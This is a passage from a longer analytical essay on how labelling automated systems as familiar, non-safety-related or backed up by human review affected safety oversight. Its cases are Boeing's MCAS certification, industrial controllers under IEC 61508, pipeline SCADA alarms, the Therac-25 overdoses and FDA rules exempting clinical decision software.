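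Boeing classified the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated that it was hazardous given training and teamwork, that a typical reaction took about four seconds, and that a reaction of more than ten seconds was catastrophic. Two pilots are far too few to show how often airline crews would react slowly, but one slow test pilot was reason enough for further study. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the result, though no rule specifically required it to.

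For certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault, and deal with it within four seconds, the time assumed in FAA guidance on runaway stabilisers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (October 2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times, just as nobody had found any for the three-second rule for autopilots. The comparison with a runaway stabiliser was also poor, because a false sensor reading shook the control column and produced wrong airspeeds and altitudes as well. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would react to all of this at once.

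Boeing staff came close to identifying the fault. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The following June an engineer asked what would happen if the reading was wrong, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Staff at a meeting that month concluded that other systems would react to a sensor failure and that there was "no need to redesign". Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

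### The pilot manuals

The milder classification depended on pilots who had been trained to recognise the problem. Boeing nevertheless removed MCAS from their manuals.

At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Just over three hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to delete MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. He wrote that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign.

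The 2013 wording helped make this request look reasonable, because an addition to a familiar system does not obviously need its own page. It also deprived pilots of one possible clue that MCAS existed. Boeing had considered a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed, but dropped it because the light for Speed Trim failures would cover both. The separate light would not have warned either crew of the fault that killed them, because it would have come on only when MCAS failed to activate.

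Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the manuals were meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft "rather than try to educate them on the system details". Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin with instructions for pilots that still did not mention MCAS. Boeing explained the system to the airlines four days later, after they asked for more information.

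### The regulator's attention

The wording seems to have affected the FAA most. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only under limited conditions, so MCAS "was not an area of emphasis" in certification and FAA engineers did not review it in detail. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX that raised certification questions, and none was specifically about MCAS.

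In findings quoted by the House committee, the Joint Authorities Technical Review panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper on it. Writing one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. This is the closest thing in the MAX records to a statement that different wording would have changed the design. But the panel made this judgement after the accidents, and it blamed scattered information as well as Boeing's choice of description.

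The FAA had also handed most of the checking to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to the company, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers (the inspector general counted 42 employees), while Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives. The FAA initially kept two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated them in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before it certified the aircraft.

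Boeing paid the representatives' salaries and supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure". AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) summarises the international panel's conclusion that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The office had so few engineers that it might have overlooked MCAS whatever the system was called.

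### "Not new" is different from "a mere tool"

Boeing's wording made MCAS sound less new than it was, but it did not describe MCAS as a tool. Nobody in the 2013 records called the software a passive instrument of the pilot. That description would have fit poorly, because MCAS moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilot and most pilots didn't know about it.

The two descriptions also reduce safety work in different ways. Calling a system "not new" lets regulators rely on earlier approvals without reexamining the questions they settled, whereas regulators who consider it "a mere tool" may leave its safety to the user even if they accept that it is new.

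Boeing did, however, rely on pilots as a backup. Its staff considered that a faulty sensor might set off MCAS repeatedly, and they decided that crews could manage with what the company later called "well-understood piloting techniques". Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that Boeing had not treated a failure of MCAS as critical because it assumed that pilots would be the ultimate safeguard. Pilots were therefore responsible for correcting MCAS even though nobody had called it a tool. Engineers can assign responsibility this way through a hazard classification alone, so it is hard to attribute similar assignments elsewhere to the tool label.

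### Whether money explains it

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, with no time in a simulator. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, its first US customer for the aircraft. Under the contract, Boeing would pay the airline $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably. Boeing would also cover training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training.

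The House committee put the cost of a simulator requirement at nearly $400 million. That total appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest only had an option to buy, as well as the 34 already delivered and 246 on firm order. Without the options, it would be about $280 million, plus the training costs. MAX simulators were also scarce. In January 2020 there were 34 worldwide, and American Airlines had one for 4,200 pilots.

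The motive to save money existed well before the meeting about Speed Trim, and the staff at that meeting mentioned cost themselves. It explains why they wanted to avoid the word "new", but it could also influence design regardless of wording. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a preliminary account of the investigation, says Boeing openly asked to leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots handle several warnings at once. Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed.

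Even close attention from the FAA's engineers did not always lead to a safer design. They objected that debris from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, a long-recognised type of hazard that nobody had relabelled. Senior FAA managers accepted Boeing's position even though at least 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot recommended against it.

Even so, the wording was probably one of the ways Boeing's financial motive affected the FAA's review. Boeing could not have told the FAA that it wanted less scrutiny of MCAS because scrutiny was expensive. It needed a reason the agency would accept, and "an addition to Speed Trim" was accurate enough to serve. For the decision to use a single sensor, the records support at most the weak form of the claim.

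### Boeing's replies and other explanations

Boeing denied hiding MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, its lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name, and had called it "new". The lawyer added that the 2013 team had decided to keep the name. Boeing also said that it had told regulators about the extension to lower speeds and that FAA staff had observed the expanded MCAS during flight tests.

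Much of this is true. The House committee accepts that some of Boeing's documents called MCAS new, and Boeing gave Southwest two slides about it in 2014. But the letter left out that the team had also agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. Boeing failed to update some certification documents after the redesign. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no breach of the rules.

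The Joint Authorities Technical Review focused more on the certification process than on terminology. Its chair, Christopher Hart, asked whether poor communication had let MCAS grow from a "relatively benign" system into "a much more aggressive" one without anyone examining the consequences. The rules for modified aircraft mainly covered each changed part and the areas it affected, and did not require an analysis of how all the changes worked together. The panel found that the FAA had followed these rules. Hart also recommended designs that remove hazards and rely as little as possible on pilots to control them.

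Others blamed the airlines and their crews. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic had fitted the aircraft with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. Photographs supposedly of his work showed a different aircraft. On the next flight MCAS activated, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not record their use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew lacked that warning. The captain of the Ethiopian flight had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. In February 2019, before the second crash, the FAA's head of aviation safety called the Lion Air accident a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance.

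Better maintenance might have saved the Lion Air flight, but these failures don't account for the design, because sensors of this kind were known to fail. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds had damaged them on American aircraft. Blaming the crew also made the first accident look like a one-off, which weakened the case for grounding the aircraft. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March 2019, three days after the second accident.

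### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail. This duty depends on what the system does, so a manufacturer can no longer avoid it by describing the system as an addition to an older one. Manufacturers must also disclose any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, which would cover a result like that of the 2012 simulator test. The Act also limits the FAA's power to delegate work on critical systems before the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

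Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, eight years after the simulator test.

Cost soon became an issue again. The Act gave manufacturers two years before every newly certified airliner would need a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by the deadline in December 2022. Congress exempted both on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. At the end of 2025, the FAA had certified neither.

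The FAA continued to delegate work to Boeing after the reform. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some newly built MAX aircraft, work that the agency had taken over in 2019. Those certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing issues them without reassessing the safety of the design.

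## Programmable controllers in industrial plants

A programmable controller is an industrial computer that runs a machine or part of a plant. It reads sensors, works through a stored program and sends commands to valves, pumps and motors, usually repeating this cycle many times a second. If the level in a tank drops, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further. Black reports in *Non Self Acting Safety Systems for the Process Industries* that the first plants under digital control were running in 1964. Black was a BP engineer speaking for an association of companies that operate such plants.

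Boeing rated an MCAS failure as less severe because it assumed that pilots would cope with it. Plant engineers also sort their equipment into classes, and they usually put an ordinary controller in the lower one, "not safety-related". British guidance, and later an international standard, prohibited companies that use this label from relying on the controller to prevent accidents.

### Control and protection

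The controller keeps a plant within its normal limits, and a separate protection system acts when the plant goes beyond its safe limits. Suppose a reactor holds chemicals that give off heat as they react. The controller measures the temperature and adjusts the flow of cooling water. If its sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller will cut the cooling while the reactor gets hotter. The protection system has its own sensor and wiring, and at a fixed temperature it shuts off the feed whatever the controller is doing. Engineers often use a valve that electrical power holds open against a spring, so the spring closes it if the power fails.

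Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, notes that companies install process controllers mainly for economic reasons. It advises them to make the protection system independent of the controller and to measure dangerous conditions as directly as possible. For a stirred reactor, that means measuring the torque on the stirrer rather than the speed of its shaft, because a shaft that has lost its blades keeps turning. The operators at Three Mile Island had only this kind of indirect reading.

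Black's association divided equipment into four categories. Category 0 covered mechanical devices that protect people without outside power, such as pressure relief valves. Category 1 covered powered systems that protect people. Category 2 covered systems that protect only the environment, equipment or production, and category 3 covered ordinary controllers. If a relief valve could keep a vessel safe by itself, HSE's detailed guidance on programmable systems did not apply to the computer controlling the pressure. Black acknowledged that one attraction of separating control from protection was that it substantially reduced assessment work.

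This resembles a scope exemption, but it relied on a relief valve rather than a human. When the valve was not enough, for example because a reactor could overheat too violently for it, a computer added to prevent the danger had to go through the full procedure.

### From a booklet to an international standard

HSE published a booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981. Black's association saw a need for guidance on the safety of electronic systems in 1983, but suspended its work the next year when HSE announced plans for its own. In its 1987 guidelines on programmable electronic systems, HSE told companies to identify the hazards, decide what measures were needed to deal with them and how reliable those measures had to be, design to that level, and check the result.

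*Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995), an HSE paper, recounts that responses to the guidelines showed a demand for a general standard. In response, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produced *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), usually called IEC 61508. The commission issued its seven parts in stages. By 2002, it had replaced the 1987 guidelines, according to Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002). A related standard, IEC 61511, applies the same approach to process plants.

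IEC 61508 has legal weight in Britain because HSE uses it to judge whether a company has met its legal duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (Ladkin, 2008). Older equipment remained a problem, and the 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Systems* (2011) covers safety systems that companies installed before 1998 and may not meet the standard.

Seventeen years passed between the booklet and the standard, and the main reason given in HSE's own papers is technical uncertainty. Brazendale writes that refineries had used computers extensively for years, but that concerns about reliability had until recently kept computers out of direct safety roles. Companies relied instead on relief valves and on shutdown systems built from electrical relays. A computer can fail in very many ways, not all of them predictable, and nobody can test every combination of inputs.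 Jones adds in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, another HSE paper, that engineers usually had failure data for hardware but little or none for software.

The engineers distrusted computers, and neither paper attributes the slow progress to a belief that controllers were passive aids. The distrust also made the delay less dangerous, because it kept the older protective devices in place. The Therac-25 radiation machine, by contrast, relied on software for protection that earlier machines had provided with hardware.

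Jones considered duplicate systems an effective way to deal with uncertain software, but wrote that they were expensive and that companies were under strong commercial pressure to limit them. He blamed this for a "spate" of cases in which software errors had led to failures or dangerous operation.

HSE's guidance describes expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from stored knowledge, as normally "operator support tools". If a company wants one to control a process directly, HSE considers that novel and expects an adequate assessment of the risks. The label therefore limits what an expert system can do without extra safety work. It offers less protection against bad advice. Jones had noticed a growing tendency to assume that the information from such systems was always right, and he listed misunderstanding by the user among the ways they could go wrong.

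### What went wrong in 34 incidents

About three and a half years after the 1987 guidelines, Jones reported that companies were still ignoring fairly simple procedures. Poor safety integrity, chiefly missing back-up systems and safety devices, was the largest category in an early group of accident and incident reports, at more than 30 per cent. Poor operation accounted for a little over 5 per cent.

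HSE published a fuller analysis in 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents in that analysis. The incident counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
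| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification was inadequate if nobody had properly worked out what the system had to do. In some of these cases the company had not analysed the plant's hazards well enough, and in others it had not considered what would happen if the controller failed in a particular way. Testing doesn't catch such mistakes, because a controller can pass every test against a specification that omits the hazard.

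HSE attributed most of the incidents to design and management, whereas Elish's moral crumple zone would lead one to expect blame to fall on careless operators. This is partly because HSE sorted the incidents by stages in a system's life, so a mistake caused by a confusing screen could count as a design fault. This choice of categories directs attention to things an engineer can change. The sample is weak evidence about how common each cause is, and Brazendale says that the results are not statistically significant. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), the second edition of the study, left the analysis unchanged and maintained that its lessons still applied.

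### How much credit a controller can have

IEC 61508 limits the reliability a company may claim for a controller not built as a safety system. The company must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. It must also support the rate it uses with experience or analysis, work out how the controller could fail dangerously, and keep the controller sufficiently independent of the protection systems. If the company claims a lower failure rate to show that the plant is safe, the controller becomes a safety-related system and must meet the standard.

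A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit works out at:

8,760 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0876 failures a year

That is about one failure every 11 years. Suppose every failure would cause an accident, and the company considers one such accident in 10,000 years tolerable. The protection system then has to reduce the risk by a factor of:

0.0876 ÷ 0.0001 = 876

The standard grades protection by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. A level 1 system fails between one in 10 and one in 100 times that the plant needs it, and each higher level is ten times stricter. An 876-fold reduction allows about one failure in 876 such occasions, near the strict end of level 2.

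The company could reduce this requirement by counting on an operator to catch some of the controller's failures. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may be able to claim a failure rate of one in 100.

| What the company counts on before the protection system | Accidents a year without it | Reduction still needed | Level required |
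|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller at the limit | 0.0876 | 876-fold | 2 |
| Controller, and an operator who misses 1 failure in 10 | 0.00876 | 88-fold | 1 |
| Controller, and an operator who misses 1 failure in 100 | 0.000876 | 9-fold | Below 1 |
| Ordinary controller claimed to fail once in 500 years (forbidden) | 0.002 | 20-fold | 1 |

The rule exists to prevent the claim in the last row. Without the rule, a company could avoid the work of building a safety-related controller, still claim that the controller is very reliable, and buy weaker protection as a result. The third row also demands more than it appears to, because HSE treats an operator and alarm as a safety system once a company claims that they miss less than one time in ten. The alarm must then meet level 1 or 2 and be independent of the controller, and someone must verify the operator's claimed performance.

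The 1995 draft that Brazendale describes required a level 2 protection system built from microprocessors to keep working after a single fault unless it could detect enough of its own faults. Level 1 had no such requirement. Counting on an operator could therefore remove a need for redundancy, as it did on the DC-9, but the company first had to quantify the operator's reliability.

This is strong evidence that playing down a system in its description need not make it less safe. The label "not safety-related" plays down a controller about as much as an engineering label can, and it does spare the company a good deal of work on the controller. But it also obliges the company to treat the controller's failure as a cause of accidents and to provide protection elsewhere. Boeing, by contrast, was able to describe MCAS as an addition to a familiar system without taking on any obligation in return.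 The rule still depends on someone recognising the hazard, and in many of the 34 incidents nobody had.

### Why operators make poor backups

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with process plants as a main example. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator then has to do the work the designers could not automate and watch the machine in case it fails.

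Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both monitoring an automated plant and taking over when the automation failed. They cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Like pilots, they also lose skills they seldom use. She suspected that early automated plants were benefiting from operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Operators also have trouble checking the computer's decisions, since companies often install a computer because it can consider more information, faster, than a person can. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training.

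Her argument also shows that human backup can come from seeing the machine as a complete replacement for the operator rather than as a tool. A designer with that aim still leaves someone in the control room to handle whatever the design does not cover.

HSE's figure of one miss in ten assumes a well-designed system and time to act. In training slides on the website of Ireland's workplace-safety regulator, Moon gives nine in ten as the typical rate at which people fail to act correctly one minute into an emergency. At that rate, an operator would reduce the risk in the example by a tenth instead of nine-tenths.

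Companies have often been careless with estimated failure rates. After an overfilled petrol tank led to the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, depot owners sent HSE studies of how they would prevent another. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these studies in detail. In all seven, human factors dominated some of the estimated failure rates, and most of the studies used some data that was unsuitable or highly uncertain. At one depot, when an alarm signalled that a tank was too full, staff had to contact the unloading ship, get its pumps stopped and shut the valves.

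Some studies also split a failure into several smaller errors and treated them as independent, although one sleeping operator could cause all of them. Chambers and colleagues warned that this could make accidents look unrealistically rare. Even so, most of the consultants who did the studies recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling. The reviewers thought this was sensible given the weak data.

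### American pipeline control rooms

Long pipelines rely more on human backup. Sensors along hundreds of miles of pipe send pressure and flow readings to a control room, where operators watch screens and can often start pumps or close valves remotely. The industry calls the software SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that SCADA had contributed to the severity of 10 of the 13 accidents it investigated on liquid pipelines between 1992 and 2004. The main problem was delay between the first signs of a leak and the operator's response. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the pipeline regulator, describes a leak near Gramercy, Louisiana, in May 1996. The software detected the leak within three minutes and raised an alarm that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it. But other alarms came 11 seconds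 before it and four seconds after it, and the operator did not read it fully. He reacted an hour later, when the same alarm appeared by itself.

That control room had been getting 150 to 200 leak alarms a day, or one every seven to ten minutes. The company later reduced them to 60. Designers set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of a leak because a missed leak is far worse than a false alarm. But after enough false alarms, operators try to guess which alarms are real. In another accident, at Kingman, the operator saw a pressure alarm and waited for the pressure to return to normal, as it had before.

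Many companies had done little to help their operators. Of 78 control centres that answered the NTSB's survey, 26 had no plan for reviewing their alarms. Only 23 of 91 had simulators, although large leaks are so rare that an operator may never see one during on-the-job training.

The regulator's accident database had no information on operators' work schedules, so fatigue could go undetected as a cause. The NTSB had asked the regulator to set limits on working hours after cases such as one in South Carolina where the operator had been awake for 17 hours. The regulator searched the database and replied that fatigue was not a factor in pipeline accidents. This is a documented case of incomplete accident records leading safety work away from a hazard, although the missing information was about the operator and not the machine.

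More automation would have helped only to a limited extent. Of 28 pipeline systems with leaks above 50,000 gallons, 16 had computerised leak detection, and in six of those 16 it was the first to find the leak. The NTSB recommended requiring such systems unless an engineering analysis showed that a line didn't need one. It also asked for better screens, alarm reviews, training with simulated leaks, and accident forms that recorded fatigue.

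Congress ordered new rules in 2006, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) proposed them in September 2008. Within a month, five trade associations jointly asked it to withdraw the proposal, calling it too broad, too burdensome and beyond what Congress had intended. PHMSA's final rule, *Pipeline Safety* (2009), was much narrower. It dropped a requirement to check every data point in existing SCADA systems against the equipment in the field, which companies had said would cost a lot for little benefit. It also dropped weekly alarm reviews and annual sign-off by a senior executive, and it exempted smaller gas networks from most of the remaining requirements.

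PHMSA also left out plants that handle liquefied natural gas, partly because their staff can walk to the equipment within minutes, whereas pipeline operators may be able to reach theirs only through SCADA. This comes close to exempting the plants because humans can back up the automation, but it reflects a real difference in what the staff can do.

The rule requires companies to define operators' duties, limit their hours, review alarms, train operators with simulated emergencies and practise running the pipeline without SCADA. Most of these measures improve human backup. PHMSA put so much of the safety work on people without playing down the technology, and it called the control room the "brain" of many pipeline systems. Judging by the records, lobbying and cost led to the narrower rule, and a slow regulator caused much of the delay before it. The NTSB had asked for a programme of operator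 training and testing in 1987, 22 years before the rule.

On 1 October 2021, leak alarms began to go off in the control room of an underwater oil pipeline near Huntington Beach, California. A ship's anchor had struck the pipeline. The company spent 14 hours troubleshooting before it shut the line down, according to the NTSB's *Pipeline Safety Management Systems*. The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) reports that the NTSB has recommended making rupture mitigation valves, which close off a broken section of pipe, mandatory on liquid and gas transmission lines. These valves would make shutdowns depend less on operators' judgement.

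## Medical software that a clinician is expected to check

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) released the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in late 1982. The machine relied on software for much of the protection that process plants still got from older devices. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the effects.

The Therac-25 acted on patients directly, but other medical software only advises a doctor or nurse. Since 2016, US law has exempted some of this advisory software from regulation because the clinician can check the advice. The exemption is much like the one that freed the hypothetical crane from independent testing.

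### How the Therac-25 overdosed patients

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved either the magnets that spread the electrons or the X-ray target and filter into the beam. A third position held only a mirror, which helped the operator aim the machine with a light. If the X-ray current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a concentrated beam of electrons.

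Radiation therapy machines traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. AECL's Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits, but the company decided not to duplicate all of them on its next model, the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner (1993) used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. They note that other companies were making the same choice, either to save money or because they trusted software more than hardware.

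On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and corrected the entry within the eight seconds that the software took to set magnets. The software checked for corrections only at the start of that period, so one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

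The operator had no way of knowing this. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain, and indicated a large underdose because the overdose had overwhelmed the radiation sensors. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after such messages, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. He died five months later. The same sequence killed another patient at the centre within weeks.

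A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a number that determined whether it would check the turntable. Zero meant that no check was needed. The number could not exceed 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes, and the program skipped the check.

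The Tyler error was also present in the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings. The same error killed two people in Texas, but the Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam each time. This is strong evidence for the value of that hardware, which AECL had left out of the Therac-25.

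### Too much confidence in software

In March 1983 AECL had analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the analysis. It reasoned that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electrical noise. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. This is lower than aviation's one in a billion, but it assumes that the program has no errors.

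AECL remained just as confident after patients were hurt. It blamed an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985 on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It then told hospitals that its modifications had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's staff did not believe that the machine had overdosed her, and their physicist later gave AECL's claim as the reason. The company's description of its machine had influenced a safety decision, but it had described the machine as extremely safe, which is different from calling it a passive instrument.

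In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital that neither a malfunction nor "any operator error" could have caused the injury, though the operator would have been the obvious one to blame if the machine were seen as a mere tool. One operator testified that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

Operators were a poor human backup. They could restart the machine up to five times after many kinds of fault, and at one clinic it reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to make such faults end the treatment. AECL instead reduced the permitted restarts from five to three. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already recommended a separate sensor to confirm the turntable's position. AECL did not include one until its final plan of corrections in July 1987,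 22 months after the consultant's report. Four of the six overdoses happened in between.

Cost may explain why AECL omitted the interlocks, but overconfidence explains the delay better than cost or the framing of the system as a mere tool. The company also failed to follow up on reports of injuries and told the Tyler hospital that it knew of no other overdoses. In *The Therac-25*, an article published 30 years after the accidents, Leveson found that many hardware engineers still placed great confidence in software.

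The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let AECL sell the machine through a procedure for products that are "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. As with Boeing's description of MCAS, a new design received less scrutiny because it resembled something familiar. Leveson and Turner do not say whether a fuller review would have found the errors, and FDA staff had little experience with software at the time.

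### A doctor's review as grounds for exemption

Medical software that gives advice raised another problem for the FDA, because the legal definition of a device was broad enough to cover almost all of it. In 1989 the agency prepared a general statement on which computer products it would regulate, according to its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019). The statement became known as the "Draft Software Policy" and was never finalized. Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps* reports that the agency eventually dropped it because software was becoming too complex, too quickly, for one policy to cover everything.

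A workshop summary from the FDA (1996) illustrates officials' thinking in the meantime. Harvey Rudolph, who spoke on software policy, said that applying every legal requirement to all medical software would be a "tremendous burden" on the agency and on medicine. He proposed exemptions based on risk, with criteria that included how serious the disease was, how soon the clinician had to use the information, and how clear the algorithm was.

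His colleague Mark Massi described how the FDA assessed programs that interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. If a program used traditional measurements and an appropriate physician read its output, reviewers would be "less concerned with algorithm performance". The FDA was openly accepting human backup as a reason to require less of the software. But because general clinicians used these programs, it still routinely asked for statistics on the accuracy of every interpretation the programs could give.

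Congress turned the idea into law in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act exempts a program from regulation as a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous heart readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals. Advice to patients does not qualify.
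4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

After giving notice and inviting comments, the health secretary can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Imagine a program that helps family doctors choose an antibiotic for a urinary infection. It reads the patient's symptoms, allergies and latest kidney test from the medical record, and ranks three drugs. Beside each drug, it shows the passage it applied from the treatment guideline and any information missing from the record. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance on the Act, suggests how the agency would treat this program and some variations on it.

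| Version of the program | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks three drugs and explains the ranking | Exempt | Meets all four conditions |
| Recommends one drug because no other is appropriate | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | Gives a specific instruction instead of options |
| Also analyses a kidney scan | Regulated | Processes a medical image |
| Sends its advice to the patient | Regulated | The user is not a health professional |
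| Does not disclose which information it used | Regulated | The doctor cannot review the basis |
| Sounds an alarm when the infection becomes life-threatening | Regulated | The doctor has too little time to review it |

The fourth condition is about what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. It does not require evidence that they catch mistakes, although the FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. Suppose the antibiotic program makes 100,000 recommendations a year and 2 per cent of them are wrong. If doctors catch nine in ten of the errors, 200 wrong prescriptions reach patients. If they catch half, 1,000 do. The program is exempt in both cases. Unlike the standard for industrial controllers, the Cures Act does not require anyone to estimate the share of errors that clinicians catch.

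### Guidance in 2022 and 2026

The FDA published its final interpretation of the four conditions on 28 September 2022. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) described it as a move towards more oversight by an agency that had by then authorised more than 500 devices involving AI and machine learning. Some predictive tools that had been in a legal grey area now counted as devices, according to a press report quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*.

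Critics thought the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that they also believed the guidance was holding back useful software, and that they included the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the two versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The 2022 guidance classed any software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the rules for some of these scores, such as a prediction of future heart problems based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would still face regulation if it predicted a heart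 problem within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows where the cutoff lies between these two cases.

The FDA applies similar leniency to programs that give a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate". It does not define the phrase, so developers must judge this themselves before deciding whether to approach the agency. The FDA also seems to expect less detailed explanations than before, as it warns developers against overloading clinicians with information and accepts a summary of the program's general approach. Summaries suit companies that want to keep their algorithms secret and may be easier to read, but they give clinicians less information to check.

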